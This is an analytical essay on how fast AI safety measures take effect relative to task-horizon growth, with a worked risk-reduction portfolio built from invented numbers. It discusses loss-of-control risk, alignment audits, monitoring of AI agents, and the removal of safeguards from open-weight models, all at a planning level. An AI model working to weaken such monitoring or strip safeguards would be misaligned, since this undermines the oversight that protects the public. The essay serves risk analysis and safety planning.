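The speed at which safety measures are put in place matters because AI models keep improving. A common measure of their progress is the task horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic all estimated that the task horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with METR's estimate of about seven months for the period since 2019.

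At four months per doubling, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. The table below applies this rate to the lead times of five measures, from the decision to the date each took or takes effect.

| Measure | Decision | In effect | Growth in task horizon over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access at Anthropic | September 2026 | October 2026 | 1.2 times |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.7 times |
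| New York's RAISE Act | March 2026 | January 2027 | 5 times |
| Anthropic's stricter security for weights | September 2023 | May 2025 | 32 times |
| Enforcement of the EU's AI Act | August 2024 | August 2026 | 64 times |

The last column shows what would happen at today's pace, although horizons grew more slowly in earlier years. It also leaves out the time legislators take to decide. Anyone planning a measure with a two-year lead time should estimate its effect on models with a horizon about 60 times longer than today's, and tests on current models may be of little use for that.

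A longer horizon doesn't mean a proportional increase in danger. A model that can do a week's work is not five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that can do a day's. The measurements are also becoming less certain, because the newest models have reached 16 hours, above which METR considers its results unreliable. But even with a doubling time of seven months, horizons would grow about elevenfold in two years.

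### What the open-weight lag does to coverage

In recent comparisons, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is roughly the time it takes for the length of tasks that AI models can complete to double. Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, a company's filter on a closed model may keep a dangerous ability from the public for only about four months.

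Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January, open-weight models gain it in May, and the risk of misuse is spread evenly over the two years from January. Suppose also that every closed developer has a perfect filter. If all attackers switch to open-weight models as soon as they can, the filters prevent misuse for only four of the 24 months. This removes 17% of the risk, or 0.26 of a halving.

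| Lag | Attackers who switch | Share of the risk covered | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | All | 17% | 0.26 |
| 4 months | Half | 58% | 1.26 |
| 12 months | All | 50% | 1 |
| 12 months | Half | 75% | 2 |

The result depends as much on attackers' behaviour as on the lag. Some attackers may lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves, and some may not realise that an open-weight model would work as well for them. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on published tests may also be worse at the long, messy work of building a weapon. But a patient attacker can wait for a better open-weight model.

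The lag also sets a deadline for defenders. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, the developer can offer it first to the people who maintain that software. They then have about four months to repair the flaws before others can find them with an open-weight model. This could work well for browsers, which update themselves, but four months is too short to stockpile vaccines.

Company-level measures address loss of control better than misuse, at least initially. The most capable systems run inside a few companies first, so if the danger comes mainly from those systems, monitoring and security there cover most of it. Open-weight models of the same ability arrive later, when people may have stronger systems to help defend against them, though this helps only if the stronger systems are themselves under control.

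### Why safety measures might keep up

One reason for optimism is that a few developers hold most of the frontier capability. METR needed the cooperation of only four companies for its review in early 2026. Six chief executives can sign an accord quickly, whereas stability control had to be installed in millions of cars. This concentration helps most with measures against loss of control. It helps less if one of the companies refuses or if a company outside the group catches up.

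Software changes spread quickly. For example, OpenAI could apply its existing safeguards to its new models as soon as it released them in August. Inventing a safeguard that works and persuading companies to use it take longer.

AI may speed up the invention of safety measures. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that people should accelerate AI applications that reduce risk, such as automated alignment research, better information security, forecasting tools and systems that verify treaties. They suggest collecting specialised training data, designing tests for the relevant skills, and persuading companies to reserve computing power for this work. Extra effort might bring the most profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, because companies will develop them soon anyway, but it could bring less profitable ones forward by many months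 or even years.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that even a small speedup can matter if it changes which of two abilities comes first. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in 12 months, and a system to detect such viruses will be ready in 14. Speeding up the detector by three months closes the two-month gap. Three months would achieve much less if the detector were five years away. One group can also accelerate a helpful tool by itself, while delaying a harmful one often requires wide agreement. But they warn that tools for coordination could also help a clique seize power.

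The evidence on AI-assisted safety work is mixed so far. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents let them review far more material, but they could not fully trust the result. Later models may do better, though they will also produce more activity to review.

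Slowing AI development would give every measure more time. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow eightfold over a two-year lead time instead of 64-fold. A pause can have a similar effect. Suppose models will become dangerous in 20 months and a law will take 24 months to put into force. The law would be four months late, but a six-month pause would make it two months early, provided that legislators kept working on it during the pause.

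A pause by one company gains much less because its competitors continue. If only the closed developers pause, open-weight models can close the four-month gap. They might not close it completely, since their developers learn partly from closed models and would probably slow down too. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this difficulty by making a pause depend on the company's lead. An analyst can treat a pause by all leading developers like the halt Barnett and Scher propose.

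### Karnofsky's case for imperfect measures

Holden Karnofsky thinks that waiting for a mature science of AI risk would take too long. Nuclear engineers assess a limited set of accidents at plants they understand, whereas people worry about a much wider range of harms from AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers may get solid answers about whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon only after such an AI exists. Developing widely used risk management methods could take decades, as it has in other industries.

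Karnofsky recommends that companies develop safety measures the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. The first frameworks followed this approach openly. OpenAI labelled its own "Beta", and Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess". Karnofsky accepts that such documents are vague and poorly justified, but he thinks the realistic alternative in 2024 was to do almost nothing. He asks critics to pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. He has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

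Governments find it harder to work this way because every change to a law can start a new political fight. Karnofsky suggests laws that require companies to publish risk management practices with certain features, such as outside audits, but let them decide the details. California and New York have since passed similar laws, and Illinois has included the audits in its own.

The argument for starting early is persuasive. A safeguard that removes 20% of the risk now can be worth more than one that removes 60% in three years, if most of the danger comes before then. But the method depends on fast revision, and Karnofsky himself says companies were too slow. OpenAI released the first models under the second version of its framework in April 2025, 16 months after publishing the beta. At today's pace, task horizons grow 16-fold in that time. Revision can also weaken a measure, as it did when Anthropic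 removed its pause pledge. An analyst who only counted revisions would record that change as an improvement, so analysts have to check what each new version adds and removes.

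## One portfolio calculated from start to finish

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the baseline risk is 10% over ten years, with 4% from misuse and 6% from loss of control. The target is 1%, so the risk has to fall tenfold, or by 3.32 halvings.

The portfolio has five measures. Model safeguards (such as filters) and screening of DNA-synthesis orders address misuse. Audits for misaligned goals and monitoring of AI agents in use address loss of control. Outside evaluation addresses both.

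Experts at a meeting on AI and biology recommended both misuse measures as layers of defence (summarised in Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that neither is compulsory for everyone, so the example gives every measure a coverage below 1. Each multiplier is 1 − (effect × coverage), so for model safeguards it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44.

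| Measure | Pathway | Effect | Coverage | Multiplier | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Misuse | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Synthesis screening | Misuse | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Alignment audits | Loss of control | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Monitoring of agents | Loss of control | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Outside evaluation | Both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The last column adds up to 4.8 halvings, but only three of the five measures act on each pathway, so neither pathway gets all 4.8. The remaining risk depends on how an analyst combines the measures and what else they assume.

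| Calculation | Remaining risk | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separate reductions | −3.5% (impossible) | None |
| Multiply within each pathway | 1.58% | 2.66 |
| Multiply, with full coverage | 0.43% | 4.54 |
| Full coverage, but 20% of the risk lies outside every measure | 2.34% | 2.09 |
| Original coverage, but the measures start after year five | 5.79% | 0.79 |

### Adding and multiplying

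By itself, the safeguards measure would remove 56% of the 4% misuse risk, or 2.24 percentage points. Screening would remove 1.92 points, audits 2.94, monitoring 3.36 and outside evaluation 3.00. These add up to 13.46 points, more than the whole risk, because the sum counts some reductions more than once.

Health researchers run into the same problem. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, list the shares of heart disease in the European Union that researchers attribute to diet, high blood pressure, smoking and other causes. The shares add up to 269%. They recommend multiplying together the shares that each cause leaves unexplained and subtracting the product from 100%, which gives a combined share of about 97%. This method assumes the causes are independent, but people combine smoking and drinking almost twice as often as they would by chance.

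Multiplying the five safety measures within each pathway gives

misuse: 4% × 0.44 × 0.52 × 0.70 = 0.64%

loss of control: 6% × 0.51 × 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.94%

The total remaining risk is 1.58%. The portfolio cuts the risk by a factor of about 6.3 but misses the target by two-thirds of a halving. A sixth measure would have to remove 37% of the remaining risk on both pathways to close the gap. The same five measures would have met the target if the baseline had been 6.3% or less.

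Multiplication is optimistic if the measures overlap. TxDOT's *5.4 Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)*, part of a road engineering manual from the Texas transport department, allows analysts to combine no more than three multipliers, because a longer list may overstate the benefit. When treatments overlap heavily, it suggests counting only the strongest. In the AI example, that means counting only safeguards for misuse and only monitoring for loss of control, which reduces the risk from 10% to 4.4%.

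As a compromise for smaller overlaps, TxDOT suggests multiplying as usual and then raising the product to the power of the smallest multiplier. For misuse, this gives 0.16 to the power of 0.44, or about 0.447. This is slightly higher than the 0.44 from safeguards alone, which would mean that the two extra measures raised the risk. The rule works better for weaker treatments, such as those in the manual's example, with multipliers of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. A range is more sensible for this portfolio. The remaining risk is about 1.6% if the measures are independent and 4.4% if the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest.

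### Full coverage and the risk that no measure reaches

With full coverage, each multiplier is 1 minus the effect. Misuse falls to 4% × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.16%, and loss of control falls to 6% × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.27%. The total of 0.43% is well below the target, even though none of the measures works better than before. Coverage of 85% for all five would be enough, since it leaves a total risk of 0.93%.

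Some of the risk may fall outside all five measures, however. A government might secretly train its own model and run its own virus laboratory, so that no company filter, order screening or outside evaluator would apply to the project. If such cases make up 20% of the risk on each pathway, they contribute 2 points that the portfolio can't reduce. Full coverage of the remaining cases reduces the other 8 points to 0.34, for a total of 2.34%. Improving the measures could lower the total only to 2%, which is still twice the target. These five measures can reach 1% only if less than about 6% of the risk falls outside all of them.

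The original coverage figures could hide this problem. They range from 60% to 80%, so all five measures could miss the same 20%. The remaining risk would then be about 2.6% instead of 1.6%, even though every number in the first table would be the same.

An analyst may also leave dangerous scenarios out of the baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds for this reason. If the 10% baseline includes only four-fifths of the real risk, the real baseline is 12.5%. With full coverage, the analyst would calculate a remaining risk of 0.43%, but the true figure would be 2.93% if the measures did nothing to reduce the omitted risk.

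### The cost of starting late

The calculation so far assumes that the measures work from the first day. If the risk is 1% a year without them and they start after year five, the first five years contribute 5% (adding the yearly risks is accurate enough at this level). The next five contribute 5% × 0.158, or 0.79%, because the portfolio leaves 15.8% of the risk. The total over the ten years is 5.79%, and even perfect measures starting after year five would have left 5%.

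| Start of the measures | Remaining risk, original coverage | Remaining risk, full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| After one year | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| After two years | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| After three years | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| After five years | 5.8% | 5.2% |

Each year of delay adds 0.84 percentage points of risk at the original coverage and 0.96 at full coverage. A two-year delay with full coverage leaves a risk of 2.34%, the same as when 20% of the risk lies outside every measure. The two are equal because two years out of ten contain 20% of the risk, and none of the five measures covers any of it during that time.

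If nothing were in place beforehand, full coverage would have to begin within about seven months to keep the decade's total risk below 1%. But if planners start immediately with the original coverage, they have almost five years to extend it to everyone, because the early measures reduce risk in the meantime. Waiting for a complete agreement before starting anything would therefore be a mistake, even though full coverage is eventually necessary.

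Measures seldom take full effect immediately. Suppose that each starts with no coverage and grows linearly, like a climate wedge, reaching the coverage in the first table at the end of year ten. The remaining risk is then 5.0%, so a portfolio that appears to supply 2.66 halvings supplies only one over the decade.

The effect of a delay depends on when the risk is highest. If the yearly risk is 0.5% for the first five years and 1.5% for the next five, starting the safety measures after year five leaves a total risk of 3.7% over the ten years. If the order is reversed, the total is 7.9%. Assuming a constant risk of 1% a year also leaves out how people and AI systems respond to one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models represent a snapshot, while attackers change tactics and defenders adapt from month to month. An analyst could add those changes to the model,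 but would need many more estimates.

### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. This example varies only the monitoring of agents and keeps everything else at its original value.

| Change to monitoring | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.5 instead of 0.7 | 1.93% |
| Effect of 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 1.24% |
| Coverage of 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 1.88% |
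| Coverage of 1.0 instead of 0.8 | 1.28% |

Raising the effect helps slightly more than raising the coverage, because the extra effect applies to 80% of the risk, while the extra coverage is only 70% effective. In general, raising the lower of the two numbers helps more. None of these changes is enough to meet the target.

Changing monitoring's effect by 0.1 moves the remaining risk by 0.17 points, the most of any of the ten effect and coverage figures. The same change in the coverage of synthesis screening moves it the least, by 0.07 points. A one-year delay adds 0.84 points, about five times as much as the change in monitoring's effect. The start date and the share of the risk outside every measure matter most in this example, because leaving 10% of the risk outside every measure adds as much as a delay of one year in ten.

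There are two ways to judge which measure matters most, which Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished for nuclear plants in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. "Risk reduction worth" is how much improving a safety feature could lower the risk, and "risk achievement worth" is how much the feature does to keep the risk at its present level. The table adapts these ideas to show what happens if a measure works perfectly where people apply it, and what happens if it stops working.

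| Measure | Remaining risk if it works perfectly at its present coverage | Remaining risk if it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 1.38% | 2.40% |
| Synthesis screening | 1.19% | 2.17% |
| Alignment audits | 1.20% | 2.49% |
| Monitoring of agents | 1.07% | 2.78% |
| Outside evaluation | 0.90% | 2.26% |

Losing monitoring would raise the risk more than losing any other measure. Perfecting outside evaluation would lower it the most, and is the only single improvement that would meet the target. Evaluation currently supplies the fewest halvings, so it has a lot of room to improve, and any improvement helps on both pathways. A planner with money for research might spend it on evaluation, while one who has to protect an existing programme from budget cuts should defend monitoring first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk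 Assessments* similarly cautions that different definitions of importance provide different insights.

Such rankings might be more dependable than the totals. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that two models can disagree about the amount of damage and still be useful if they rank safety measures in the same order. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) also weakens one control at a time in a model of AI agents. In its simulations, uncertainty about the inputs widened the range of possible risk but didn't change which of two scenarios was more dangerous.

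If misuse accounts for 6% and loss of control for 4%, instead of the other way round, the risk remaining under the five-measure portfolio hardly changes, at 1.59%. But model safeguards replace monitoring as the worst measure to lose, because the remaining risk rises to 2.81% if they stop working. Ranking these measures therefore requires a good estimate of how the risk divides between the pathways.

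Changing one input at a time also misses errors that occur together. If the analyst has overestimated all five effects by 0.1, the remaining risk is 2.31%. If the analyst has underestimated them all by 0.1, it is 1.03%, very close to the target. Errors of the same size in random directions would partly cancel out and typically move the answer by only about 0.3 percentage points, so an analyst's general optimism can distort the result more than five unrelated errors.

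### What invented inputs cannot show

The example can't show that these five measures would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe to 1.6%, or even reduce it, because nobody has measured any of the ten effect and coverage figures. The two misuse measures, safeguards and screening, have a combined multiplier of 0.23 in the example. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts for similar measures imply 0.32, which would raise the remaining risk to 1.84%. The example may therefore overstate how much these two measures reduce the risk.

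Ranges would show the uncertainty in the inputs better than single figures. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, then draw thousands of random combinations to see how the result varies. The output is a statement such as "there is a 15% chance that the remaining risk is below 1%". But the simulation also requires estimates of which inputs tend to be high or low together. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the example treats every pair as unrelated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says this assumption is rarely justified, partly because a model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Estimating all 45 relationships could introduce more uncertainty than it removes, which is a reason to keep the number of inputs small.

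Road engineers have much better data and still struggle to estimate the combined effect of several measures. TxDOT tells analysts to use multipliers rated at least three stars out of five for reliability whenever possible, and to choose ones from roads similar to their own. Yet the CMF Clearinghouse (2011), an American database of such multipliers, reported that relatively few existed for specific combinations of treatments. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects* found very little evidence on which to base a model of how road safety measures combine. Engineers can at least install two treatments at a junction and count the crashes afterwards, but there is no equivalent test for AI catastrophes.

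The quality of evidence an analyst needs depends on the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that enforcing a risk limit may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while rough estimates may be enough for choosing which measures to work on. With the invented inputs, the remaining risk runs from 0.43% to 5.79%, depending on coverage and timing. Planners couldn't use that range to certify that the 1% target had been met. But it could give them a reason to find out how much of the real risk their measures don't cover, and how soon the measures could start, before spending years refining the effect of any one of them.
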